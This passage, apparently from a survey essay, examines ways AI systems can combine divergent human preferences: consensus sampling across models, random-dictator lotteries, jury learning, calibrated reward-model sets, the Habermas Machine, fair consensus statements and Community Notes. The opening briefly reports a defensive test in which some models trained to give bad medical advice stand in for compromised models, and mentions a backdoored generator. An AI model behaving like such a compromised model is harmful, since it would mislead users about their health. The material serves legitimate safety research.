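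A stricter rule did much better on the medical questions. It starts from the model as it was before the extra training and keeps only changes that all four models made in the same direction. Even when three of the four had learned to give bad advice, at most 5% of the new model's medical answers were bad. The new model still learned to classify what users wanted, a skill all four had learned. Falling back on the starting model worked well because that model was safe in this test. The models that had learned bad advice differed only in the random numbers used during training, so the test doesn't show how well the rule works with independently collected data.

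### Why common outputs still have an advantage

Consensus sampling doesn't combine preferences. A model's probability for an output describes how often the model would write it, not how good anybody thinks it is. The algorithm doesn't use or produce rankings, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. Each output it returns was written by a single model, and the other models affect only whether the algorithm releases it. The method still strongly favours outputs that many models would write.

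Suppose eleven models each represent one of the eleven reviewers and always write that reviewer's favourite answer. Five write A, four write B and two write C. The table gives the chance that a single try returns each answer.

| Models assumed safe | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 33% | 22% | 0% |
| 11 | 45% | 36% | 18% |

An answer needs support from at least *k* − *s* + 1 models, so *s* sets the quorum. With *s* = 6, an answer needs six supporters and the algorithm always abstains. With *s* = 7, it needs five, and only A can be published. The reviewers' second and third choices have no effect, so the majority cycle never arises. However, two reviewers may never see their favourite published.

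The result also depends on how the answers are worded. If three of A's models write one version of the answer and two write a slightly different one, then with *s* = 9 the chance of returning A on each try drops from 33% to 11%, and B becomes more likely than A. Narang and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained one model to introduce its jokes with "Joke" and another with "Humor". The combined predictions produced only 5 introductions in 128 responses. Counting similar phrases as partial agreement raised this to 111, but somebody has to decide which phrases are similar enough. Whoever assembles the panel can also affect the result, since adding several copies of one model can give its outputs the support they need.

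The algorithm also rejects an excellent answer that only one model would give, unless *s* equals *k*. Kalai and colleagues accept this as unavoidable, because a model that seems uniquely brilliant could be the malicious one. As an example, they cite a random number generator that a US standards body approved when it seemed the best design available, and that turned out years later to contain a deliberate backdoor.

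## What happens if one evaluator is drawn at random?

A panel that uses a random draw gives each member an equal chance of being picked and follows the first choice of the member drawn. This always produces an answer, which neither the unanimity rule nor consensus sampling guarantees. With the eleven reviewers, A has a 5/11 chance of publication (45%), B has 4/11 (36%) and C has 2/11 (18%).

The three slightly worse copies of C don't change these chances, because no reviewer puts a copy first. If some reviewers preferred a copy to the original, it would lower only the original's chance. For example, if two of A's five supporters preferred a near-copy of A, the two versions would have chances of 3/11 and 2/11, still 5/11 in total. Under plurality, the same split would make B the winner.

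The majority cycle doesn't matter either, since the panel never compares majorities. The reviewer drawn is a dictator for that decision, but every reviewer has the same chance of being drawn. Packing the panel has only a gradual effect. Adding two more supporters of C raises C's chance of being chosen from 18% to 31%, while a single extra member can flip the result of a close vote.

On average, though, 4.1 of the eleven reviewers see their favourite published under the draw, compared with five if the panel always chose A. The draw also uses only each reviewer's first choice, so B wins more than a third of the time even though seven reviewers prefer A to B.

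### Why nobody gains by lying

A reviewer's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it decides the result. Reviewers who name anything other than their true favourite can therefore only make the result worse for themselves.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, worked out which other lotteries have this property. Evaluators submit rankings without ties, and a scheme turns the rankings into a probability for each option. An evaluator manipulates the scheme if a false ranking gives them a better result on average, by their own values. Gibbard proved that every scheme immune to manipulation is a lottery over procedures that each either count only one evaluator's ballot or allow only two options to win.

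One of his examples is to draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them. The eleven reviewers would then publish each of A, B and C a third of the time, because each wins one of the three possible votes. But with the three copies of C added, there are 15 possible pairs, and a copy wins six of them (three against A and three against another copy). So 40% of the time, the panel would publish a text that all eleven reviewers consider worse than C.

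Suppose we also require that an option never wins if everyone ranks some other option above it. With three or more options, the only schemes left are those that draw an evaluator at random and follow their first choice. A scheme that sometimes limits the choice to two options, x and y, can pick one of them even when everyone ranks a third option, z, first. A scheme that sometimes uses one evaluator's ballot but doesn't pick that evaluator's favourite can likewise pick an option that everyone ranks below another when all the ballots are identical. The evaluators' chances of being drawn may differ, but only equal chances treat everyone alike, as Brandl (2015) points out in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*.

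If the reviewer drawn likes A and B equally, the panel can break the tie by drawing a second reviewer to choose between them. Reviewers still gain nothing by lying, and the panel still never picks an option when another is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

Later work has found little room to improve on the draw. According to *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022), a manipulation-proof scheme that includes no random draw of an evaluator can't guarantee a chance below 1/*m* of choosing such an inferior option, where *m* is the number of options. Ignoring the ballots and picking an option at random would give the same 1/*m* chance.

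The draw also leaves the result to chance when people nearly agree. If ten of eleven reviewers put A first, it picks something else one time in eleven. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) considers rules that have to deter lies only from evaluators who value the options in certain ways. If these include people who barely prefer their favourite to their second choice, no rule that avoids inferior options can leave much less to chance than the draw does. Such people lose almost nothing by abandoning a favourite with few supporters, so they would do it whenever it gave their second choice a noticeably better chance.

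### The compromise that nobody ranks first

Suppose Anna and Ben each value their own favourite at 10, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 9.

| Result | Value to Anna | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's favourite | 10 | 0 |
| Ben's favourite | 0 | 10 |
| Compromise | 9 | 9 |
| Random draw, on average | 5 | 5 |

Both evaluators prefer the compromise to a random draw, but the draw can never select it because neither ranks it first. After the draw, they don't both prefer any other option to the result, so the loss is visible only beforehand.

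Gibbard proved that no other lottery fixes this. If a scheme can't be manipulated and never produces a lottery that everyone would exchange for another, then one fixed evaluator always decides. This is partly because rankings don't record how strongly evaluators prefer one option to another. If the compromise were worth only 1 to each of them, Anna and Ben would submit the same ballots as before, but both would prefer the draw to the compromise.

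The evaluators could still agree to accept the compromise before anyone draws a name. This is the unanimity rule with a random draw as the default, and it works well for two people. On a panel of eleven, one member who prefers to gamble can block the compromise for the other ten.

Gibbard called drawing a ballot from a hat unattractive and judged all the schemes his theorem permits "grossly defective" for community decisions. That seems right for a town that must choose one site for a hospital, but less clearly so for a language model that answers similar prompts thousands of times. Over 1,100 requests, the draw would return about 500 As, 400 Bs and 200 Cs, so each answer would appear in proportion to the number of reviewers who favour it.

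### Juries of simulated annotators

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) draws a whole jury of annotators. The system classifies online comments as toxic or not, and its user chooses what kinds of people sit on the jury. Like the classifier with a final layer for each annotator, it first predicts individual answers.

1. A language model turns a comment into a list of numbers. A network of the kind that recommends films combines these with what it has learned about each annotator and the groups the annotator belongs to, and predicts the annotator's score.
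2. The user fills twelve seats by describing who should sit in each, for example a Black woman or a political conservative. The user can also name particular annotators.
3. The program draws annotators who fit these descriptions at random and averages their predicted scores.
4. It repeats the draw 100 times and returns the median of the 100 averages. It also reports how many of the juries would have decided the other way.

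The user can vary the jury by topic, for instance by giving six seats to women when a comment concerns harassment of women. The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 social media comments. Five annotators from a pool of 17,280 had scored each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). If a score of 1 or more counts as toxic, annotators disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time. The table shows how closely three models predicted the scores individual annotators gave to new comments.

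| What the model used | Average error on the 0–4 scale |
|---|---|
| The comment | 0.90 |
| The comment and the annotator's groups | 0.81 |
| The comment, the groups and the individual annotator | 0.61 |

Information about individual annotators reduced the error more than information about their groups did, and the same was later true for the winner of the Learning With Disagreements competition. This limits how much a user can control by filling jury seats according to race, gender or politics. The jury model's error also varied less between groups. The standard model's average error was 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators, while the jury model's was 0.62 and 0.65.

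Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit, to see what juries they would choose, and analysed the juries that 16 of them chose. Most said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to the groups that the sample comments targeted. The share of non-White members was 2.9 times as high in the juries as among the dataset's annotators, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high.

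The moderators' juries changed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Pairs of annotators disagreed more often about the comments whose classification changed (46.4% of the time) than about the rest (37.2%).

The comparison changed both the model and the jurors, so some of these changes may have come from the new model. Even for panels drawn from the dataset as it was, the jury model predicted average scores better than the standard one, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41. The 13.6% figure shows that the choice of annotators can matter a good deal, but it doesn't measure whether the new decisions were better.

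### Merging returns inside the jury

Jury learning keeps the annotators' scores separate until the last step, then averages them. If nine jurors score a comment 0 and three score it 4, the average is 1 and the jury calls the comment toxic, although three-quarters of the jurors found nothing wrong with it. With yes-or-no labels, the system takes a majority vote instead, so the same three jurors would be outvoted.

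The repeated draws also remove most of the randomness that gives minorities a share of the results in a simple random draw. In the earlier example, members of the targeted group call jokes that reuse a slur harmless, and the other reviewers call them offensive. A jury of twelve that decides by majority vote would label every such joke harmless if the targeted group had seven seats, and offensive if it had five. Whoever allocates the seats therefore decides which group loses every time.

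Gordon and colleagues accept this. They want to make someone choose openly whose views count, instead of leaving it to whoever happened to label the data. They warn that a user who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a platform might use the jury to avoid blame for its own policy. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up and letting outsiders try other juries, which exposes the choice to criticism but doesn't settle who should make it.

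### Reward models that match the annotators' disagreements

RLHF normally turns everyone's comparisons into one set of scores, roughly a Borda count. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead trains several reward models and gives each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the reward models that prefer one response have a total weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer it. For example, if 70% of annotators prefer x to y, the reward models that prefer x to y should have 70% of the weight.

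The error is the average squared gap between these two shares, over all prompts and pairs. It is zero for a set of three reward models that copy the eleven reviewers' three rankings and have weights of 5/11, 4/11 and 2/11. The table compares the reviewers with two smaller sets of models. The first has one model, which ranks A, B, C. The second gives that model a weight of 6/11 and adds another, weighted 5/11, which ranks B, C, A.

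| | Reviewers | One reward model | Two reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 64% | 100% | 55% |
| Prefer B to C | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Prefer C to A | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Average squared error | | 0.154 | 0.017 |

The second model removes nearly nine-tenths of the error, but neither model puts C first, so C would never be chosen, even though it is two reviewers' favourite. A set can therefore be well calibrated and still leave out a minority.

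Even a perfectly calibrated set of reward models can misrepresent the annotators' first choices. Suppose half the annotators rank A, B, C and the other half rank C, B, A, so every pair splits 50–50. Two equally weighted reward models that rank B, A, C and C, A, B produce the same splits, so the set is perfectly calibrated. Yet it puts B first half the time, though no annotator does, and never puts A first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparisons can't reveal such differences, and that annotators would need to rank larger groups of responses.

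This ambiguity comes from leaving out annotators' identities. Without them, developers don't have to sort people into groups in advance or collect enough labels from each person to model them separately, but the reward models don't correspond to particular people or groups.

### How many reward models are enough?

A small set of reward models can represent a large population for the same reason an opinion poll can. Suppose we draw *k* annotators at random and give each an equally weighted reward model that copies their preferences. If a share *p* of the population prefers x to y, the average squared error for that pair is *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is at most 1/4, the average error is at most 1/(4*k*), and at least one possible draw must do as well as the average.

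A set of 1/(4ε) reward models, rounded up, can therefore achieve an error of ε. For ε = 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points, 25 reward models are enough, and for a typical gap of 5 points, 100 are enough. These numbers don't depend on the size of the population. But the argument proves only that a good set exists, not that developers can find it, since they never see the annotators' complete preferences.

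Finding a perfectly calibrated set is much harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard, so no method can do it quickly in every case unless many other problems that computer scientists believe are hard also have fast solutions. This is true even for a single prompt when the exact share of annotators who prefer each response is known for every pair. The difficulty doesn't come from needing many reward models, because a perfect set for ten responses never needs more than 46.

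Some combinations of shares are impossible. For example, no group can have 90% preferring A to B, 90% preferring B to C and 90% preferring C to A. Each person's ranking can agree with at most two of those preferences, so the three shares can't add up to more than 200%. (For the eleven reviewers, they add up to exactly 200%.) With many responses, there are far too many restrictions to check one by one. A fast way to tell which combinations are possible would also solve the known hard problem of ordering items to contradict as few one-way comparisons as possible.

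### Training the set and testing it

Halpern and colleagues use an approximate method that adds one reward model at a time.

1. Train a reward model to match the share of annotators who preferred each response, instead of the majority's choice.
2. For each pair, subtract the set's current share from the annotators' share. If 70% of annotators prefer x and the only reward model prefers x, the difference is 70% − 100% = −30%.
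3. Train the next reward model on these differences, so that it concentrates on the pairs the set represents worst. In the example, it learns to lean towards y.
4. Add it to the set, adjust all the weights to reduce the error, and return to step 2.

They trained sets of eight, starting from a language model with eight billion parameters, on four public datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs of responses | Annotators per pair | Average majority |
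|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

The annotators in PersonalLLM were ten existing reward models, not people. On held-out prompts, two to four reward models were enough to achieve a lower error than any single reward model could, even one that always sided with the majority. The improvement levelled off at about six.

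Beating a single model in that comparison is easier than it looks, because a single model that takes a side has to represent a 60–40 split as 100–0. Two opposite reward models with equal weights would represent a 50–50 split for any responses, even if they had learned nothing about the annotators. A little algebra shows that this pair has a lower error than the best single model whenever the average majority is below 75%, as it is for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The results on PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR are therefore better evidence that the sets learned something about the annotators. Comparing the sets with one ordinary reward model that reports a probability for each pair of responses would also help.

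When the researchers had the reward models rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, the rankings differed within every set, though least on the Reddit data. The top-ranked responses differed mostly in tone and emphasis. For a prompt about whether the Bible is based on facts, one reward model's top response was about spiritual guidance and another's was a single short sentence, but all five of the published top responses were cautious and neutral. An atheist and an evangelical Christian might each feel that none of them expressed their view.

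### Removing extreme reward models

A calibrated set may include a reward model that most people would find repellent. Halpern and colleagues give each reward model a disagreement score, defined as how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator about a random pair. They count a model as an outlier if its score exceeds β times the lowest score any reward model could achieve, plus a margin of (β + 1)√ε. A larger β makes the test more tolerant.

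Outliers provably have at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight. Developers can remove the reward models that differ most from the set as a whole, up to that weight, and rescale the remaining weights. The error is then at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))². For example, suppose the lowest possible disagreement is 2%, ε is 0.0001 and β is 11. A reward model is then an outlier if it disagrees more than 34% of the time, and outliers have at most 10% of the weight. Removing them raises the typical gap, which is the square root of the error, from 1 percentage point to at most 11.

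The guarantee is much weaker where people disagree a lot. In MultiPref, an average of 37% of annotators are in the minority, so every reward model must disagree with annotators at least 37% of the time. At β = 3, a model would count as an outlier only if it disagreed more than 111% of the time, which is impossible. With a lower β, the test can identify some outliers, but the limit on their weight is then above 50%, so the guarantee is very weak for the set that remains.

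The test also measures how unpopular a ranking is rather than how much harm it would do. In the eleven-reviewer example, the ranking C, A, B disagrees with the panel most often, at 55%, compared with 42% for B, C, A and 36% for A, B, C. Pruning would therefore begin with the two reviewers who hold C, A, B, the smallest group, even if they differ from the others only in liking short answers.

### Three ways to use the set

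Developers can train a separate language model on each reward model, but they still have to decide which language model answers a given user. Halpern and colleagues describe three possibilities, adapted from a 2024 paper by Taylor Sorensen and others.

To show a range of answers, the system asks every model and presents them side by side, as a panel does when it reports each member's result. This suits advice and brainstorming, where a user can consider several views, but it takes more computing time and gives the user more to read. It is worthwhile only if the answers differ. Five cautious paragraphs about the Bible, for example, would add little to one. The system can combine the answers into a single statement, but then the user no longer sees them separately.

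The system can pick the model that best fits a preference the user has declared. A user who wants C gets C every time, and other users don't have to read it. Telling one model to adopt a particular point of view would be simpler, but Halpern and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell as evidence that models often do this inconsistently or fall back on stereotypes. Separately trained models might do better, but the user still needs a way to find the right one. A sample of the user's past choices would probably be a better guide than age or gender.

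Reward models can take the place of people in the random draw. The system then picks one with probability proportional to its weight. Halpern and colleagues advise using this method for stories, images and recommendations. Ordinary training tends to make a model repeat a few high-scoring responses, and sampling brings back some variety.

Halpern and colleagues tested the reward models but not these three uses. Instead of training separate language models, they had each reward model score responses that one model had already written, and selected the response it scored highest. Their experiments therefore don't show whether users can find a model that suits them, or whether users would prefer a range of answers to a single one.

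### Inconsistent answers

If a system draws a new evaluator for every request, two people who ask the same question may get different answers, and neither did anything to deserve the difference. This hardly matters for a story or a choice of wording, but it is a serious objection if the system decides whose comment to delete or whose application to reject, because people reasonably expect similar cases to be treated alike. The usual reply is that an equal chance is fairer than a rule under which the same minority always loses. This is more convincing when each person faces many small decisions, so that their luck evens out, than when they face one large one.

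Drawing one evaluator at random works less well for questions of fact. It is only as accurate as the average evaluator, because independent errors don't cancel out as they do in a majority vote. If one annotator in ten denies that vitamin D deficiency can weaken bones, about one user in ten would get that wrong answer.

Drawing separately for connected questions can produce contradictions. If the court in the contract case drew a judge separately for each of its three questions, its findings would contradict each other 48% of the time (13 in 27). Drawing one judge for the whole case avoids this, because each judge's answers are consistent. The defendant then has a one in three chance of losing, since only one of the three judges finds him liable.

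A chatbot could likewise draw one model per conversation, or assign each user a model permanently. Permanent assignment would make its answers consistent for each user, but an unlucky user would be stuck with a poor match, so it makes sense to let people switch.

### Extreme draws

A random draw gives even a rare view some chance of deciding the result. If one evaluator in 1,000 would help a stranger build a bomb, a system that handles a million such requests would help about 1,000 times. A view this rare almost always loses a vote, so a random draw is clearly worse than voting for dangerous requests.

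Developers can limit the draw to responses that have already passed a safety check, or require a quorum, as consensus sampling does. But a quorum of three excludes C, which has two supporters, as well as any dangerous answer with two. To keep harmless minority tastes and remove dangerous ones, developers need a standard of harm that doesn't depend on popularity.

Halpern and colleagues also don't recommend calibration for every subject. On highly contested or sensitive questions, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than an answer that mirrors the population's views. They add that frequent refusals make a system less useful, and that a supposedly neutral answer can have a hidden slant.

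### Personalisation and echo chambers

Letting users choose avoids the bad luck of a random draw. Developers could in principle go further and fit a reward model to each user. But most users provide too little data for this, so such methods have to use data from similar people or adjust only a small part of the model. Extreme personalisation could also reinforce people's biases, for example by never showing criticism to a user who dislikes it.

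Halpern and colleagues see a small set of reward models as a middle course, because it can't adapt to every prejudice of every user. But even two models, one for each side of a political dispute, could create echo chambers, since every user could choose to hear only their own side. What the models disagree about probably matters more than how many there are. Letting users choose between two accounts of who won an election is more likely to divide a society than letting them choose between short and detailed answers.

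Sampling in proportion exposes users to views they didn't ask for. Showing a range of answers does this more openly, because users can see that the answers conflict. Both methods counter echo chambers only by giving users some answers they like less, so a company that competes for users has a reason to let them choose instead.

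## Do methods that search for common ground avoid combining preferences?

A random draw never picks a compromise that nobody ranks first, and the unanimity rule can only identify agreement that already exists. Several newer systems try to write or select a text that a divided group can accept. Most still combine preferences, because they produce many candidate texts and need a rule for choosing among them.

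### Writing a consensus statement

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write statements for small groups of people in the UK. In all, 3,211 people in 746 groups discussed questions such as whether to renationalise the railways.

1. Four or five people each write a short opinion.
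2. The language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model reads one person's opinion at a time and predicts how strongly that person would agree with each candidate.
4. A formula merges the predictions into one score per candidate, and the system returns the candidate with the highest score.

Preferences stay separate until step 4. If *u* is a person's predicted agreement, the formula is:

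score = (average of *u*<sup>1−α</sup>)<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

The number α sets how heavily the formula penalises inequality. At α = 0 the score is the ordinary average, and as α grows, the score approaches the agreement of the least satisfied person. Suppose five people would rate one statement 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2, and all five would rate another 5. The first statement wins by 6 to 5 at α = 0, but the second wins by 5 to 4.67 at α = 2. Any such formula requires one person's 5 to mean the same as another's, an assumption Arrow rejected.

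In their experiments, Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference in average or lowest agreement between a formula that maximizes the average and one that favours the least satisfied person. One plausible reason is that the same model generated all 16 candidates from the same opinions, so the candidates may not have differed much.

About half the discussions began with people on both sides of the question. In 40.8% of these, at least one of the system's statements got some agreement from everyone. The statements depended on whose opinions the model had read. When the researchers secretly left out one or two members' opinions, those members rated their agreement about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, though their ratings of the writing quality were about the same.

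### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) develops this system into the Habermas Machine, which replaces the formula with an election. The reward model predicts how each participant would rank the 16 candidates, and the Schulze method picks the winner from these rankings.

The Schulze method compares chains of majority wins. A chain's strength is the number of votes for the winning side in its weakest win. Among the eleven reviewers, A beats B with 7 votes and B beats C with 9, so the chain from A to C has a strength of 7. C beats A directly, but with only 6 votes. The chain from B back to A runs through C and also has a strength of 6. A therefore wins, although six of the eleven reviewers prefer C to A. Adding copies of C would not change this, which is partly why Tessler and colleagues chose the method.

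The system runs this simulated election several times to produce a few statements, which the participants rank themselves. The Schulze method also picks the winner from their rankings. Each participant then writes a critique of the winner, the model drafts new candidates that take the critiques into account, and the system repeats both the simulated elections and the election among participants.

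The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that, in tests that removed one component of the system at a time, the simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, participants can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings. They might also gain by exaggerating their written opinions to change the rankings the model predicts for them. The essay warns that language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, so a participant could lose a simulated election because the model predicted their ranking wrongly.

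### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. In 75 groups, they compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator, and participants preferred the system's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, although they had some training and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred. This test did not include the critique round. The system's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105, but participants still agreed more with the system's after the researchers accounted for length.

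In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. Their opinions on the questions also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Opinions did not move closer together when people read each other's opinions without a group statement. The human mediators' statements seemed to bring people together similarly when the group preferred them, so the effect may come from mediation in general rather than from AI.

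The team repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weeks. Agreement within groups again increased. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but opinions on Brexit did not change. This is a useful replication, though the same researchers carried it out.

Tessler and colleagues measured minorities' influence with software that places each text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had 29% of the weight in the first statements. After the critiques, their weight rose to 36%. People's opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority in 20% to 26%. A statement can also lean towards the minority by adding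 qualifications, but whoever acts on it may still have to say yes or no.

### Agreement or acceptable wording

A high approval rating can mean that people have found something they all believe, or that the model has found wording nobody objects to. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that we can't tell from the Habermas Machine's results which of these happened, and proposes testing whether participants have taken in each other's reasoning. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a statement would be useful as a report of the disagreement, but it would not be a shared position.

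Other critics question the goal of reaching agreement. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design overvalues agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions in private, with no chance to argue with each other. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a related objection by Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Working in private does, however, mean that nobody has to state an unpopular view in front of the group.

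These worries grow with the size of the group. The essay on AI mediation warns that a system designed to win approval from thousands of people might produce short, bland statements. It suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements ten at a time until one remains. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, which is harder when a model processes 1,000 opinions at once. But if each stage followed its majority, 216 of the 1,000 residents could determine the result: six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters.

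*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) still uses voting, but looks for a rule better suited to finding common ground, one that guarantees minorities some influence and lets them avoid the statements they dislike most. It also examines whether a few runs of the system are enough to find a good statement, since the number of possible statements is practically unlimited and a voting rule can only choose among those the model has written.

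### Several statements in proportion

A group doesn't have to settle on a single text. *Habermolt* (2026) describes Pol.is, an online platform that sorts participants by how they vote on one another's comments and shows where the resulting groups disagree. Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues proposed generative social choice, which produces a short list of statements that represents the population proportionally.

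Suppose 100 people are to have five statements, so that each statement stands for 20 people.

1. A language model looks for the statement that some group of 20 would like best, judged by the least satisfied of the 20.
2. The method assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it most and sets them aside.
3. It repeats this with the people who remain until everybody has a statement.

The guarantee is that no 20 people can all give some other statement at least a certain rating, say 6, while all of them rate their assigned statements below 6. When the first of the 20 received a statement, all 20 were still waiting, so the model could have chosen the statement they all rate at 6 or more. Everyone who received the statement it chose, including that first person, must therefore have rated it at least 6.

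This avoids one winner for the whole population but still merges preferences within each group of 20. A minority of 15 has no guarantee and may have to share a statement with five people who disagree with them. The proof also assumes that the model always finds the best statement. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2026) objects that nobody can check this, because the model makes its trade-offs implicitly as it writes.

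### Building a statement token by token

Blair and Larson therefore apply a fairness rule while the statement is being written. They represent each participant with a separate language model prompted with that participant's opinion. A statement's value to a participant is the probability that their model would write it, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its successive parts.

In one of their examples, one person wants solar power and another wants nuclear. The solar supporter's model gives "invest in clean energy" a probability of 0.7 and the continuation "with a diverse portfolio" 0.8, which multiply to 0.56. The nuclear supporter's model gives the same phrases 0.7 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.63. "Go nuclear" scores only 0.2 for the solar supporter and 0.6 for the nuclear supporter, so the diverse portfolio is better for both. Consensus sampling also compares models' probabilities,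 but it does not produce a compromise.

One version of the method produces a lottery over statements, with probabilities that maximize the product of the participants' average values, a quantity called Nash welfare. If anyone's average value is zero, the product is zero too, so the lottery has to give everyone some chance of a statement they value. If eleven reviewers each value only their favourite, the chances are the same as if one reviewer were drawn at random to choose.

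Unlike the random draw, the lottery can pick a second choice that everyone likes. Anna and Ben each valued the compromise at 9, which gives a product of 9 × 9 = 81, while a coin toss between their favourites gives 5 × 5 = 25. The lottery therefore always picks the compromise.

Blair and Larson prove that the lottery is in the ex-ante core, meaning no group could use its proportional share of the probability to make at least one of its members better off and none worse off. The two reviewers who want C make up 2/11 of the panel. If they put their whole share on C, it would have a 2/11 chance, which the lottery already gives it. Plurality fails this test because it would always choose A, and those two reviewers could do better by leaving with their share.

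This kind of fairness doesn't remove the incentive to lie. If Anna claims that the compromise is worth only 4 to her, the lottery picks her favourite with a one in six chance and the compromise otherwise. Measured by their real values, Anna's average rises from 9 to 9.17 and Ben's falls from 9 to 7.5. In practice she would have to misstate her preferences through her written opinion, which is less precise than a number.

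The number of possible statements grows too fast for the lottery to include them all, so Blair and Larson group tokens into larger chunks. The guarantee then covers only the statements that remain. They prove that the resulting loss in Nash welfare has no upper limit, because the chunks may leave out statements that everyone values highly.

When a group needs one statement, Blair and Larson search for the text that does best for the least satisfied participant. They have no fairness guarantee for this version. They tested it on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, using perplexity, which is higher when a participant's model assigns a text lower probability. The table gives the average perplexity for the participant with the worst result, so lower is better.

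| Method | Perplexity for the worst-off participant |
|---|---|
| Keep the four best partial statements at each step | 2.87 |
| Look four steps ahead before choosing each step | 4.18 |
| Write four complete statements and keep the best | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with a prompted model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statements | 15.69 |

The searches were designed to do well on this measure, and the same small model wrote their statements, stood in for the participants and scored the results. The original Habermas Machine used a different model, which may explain part of its poor score. In a separate check, Blair and Larson compared the model's probabilities with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion. The correlation was positive and rose when the model was given more of a person's opinion, but it remained fairly low. Searching during the writing works better by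 the model's standard, but no participants rated these statements, so it is unclear whether people would prefer them.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, selects among texts that people have already written. Volunteers propose notes that correct or add context to a post, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The core of the published algorithm predicts each rating like this:

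rating = overall average + rater's intercept + note's intercept + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater's intercept measures how generous the rater generally is. The two viewpoint numbers, one for the rater and one for the note, capture the main division among raters. The algorithm works out raters' positions from who tends to agree with whom, so nobody has to label them as left or right. The predicted rating goes up if the rater's and note's viewpoint numbers have the same sign and down if the signs differ. The note's intercept is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for viewpoint. In the standard version, a note needs an intercept of about 0.40 to appear publicly.

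Suppose that 80 raters have a viewpoint of −1, 20 have a viewpoint of +1, and the overall average plus each rater's intercept equals 0.3.

| | Average rating from the 80 | Average rating from the 20 | Average of all 100 | Note's viewpoint | Note's intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note X | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.78 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| Note Y | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 |

X has the higher average, but only Y appears. For X, 0.3 + 0.30 + 0.30 gives the larger camp's rating of 0.90, and 0.3 + 0.30 − 0.30 gives the smaller camp's 0.30. Having four times as many supporters doesn't help X, because the intercept measures approval midway between the camps. (The real algorithm also penalizes large numbers, especially large intercepts, so a note needs enough ratings to pass.)

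This method still combines preferences, because it turns all the ratings into one number with a cut-off. It gives the smaller camp something close to a veto, but only along the division the algorithm has found. If a tenth of each camp rated Y at 0 for a reason unrelated to that division, and the others gave it 0.83 on average, Y's intercept would still be about 0.45. A minority spread across both camps can be outvoted, just as it would under an ordinary average.

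The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of the 1.76 million notes in X's public data from January 2021 to March 2025 never appeared. Some of these didn't deserve to appear, and many had too few ratings to be judged. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that when a note did appear on a post, it cut later reposts by about 46%. Over the post's whole lifetime the reduction was only a little over a tenth, because most of the sharing had happened before the note arrived.

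### When there is no common ground

These methods differ most when the members of a group have no position in common. Suppose three people want to build a road and two don't. On a scale from 1 to 7, everyone rates their own side's statement 7 and the other side's 1. They all give 5 to a vague statement that the council should consider everyone's interests.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues' average | The vague statement (5, compared with 4.6 for building) |
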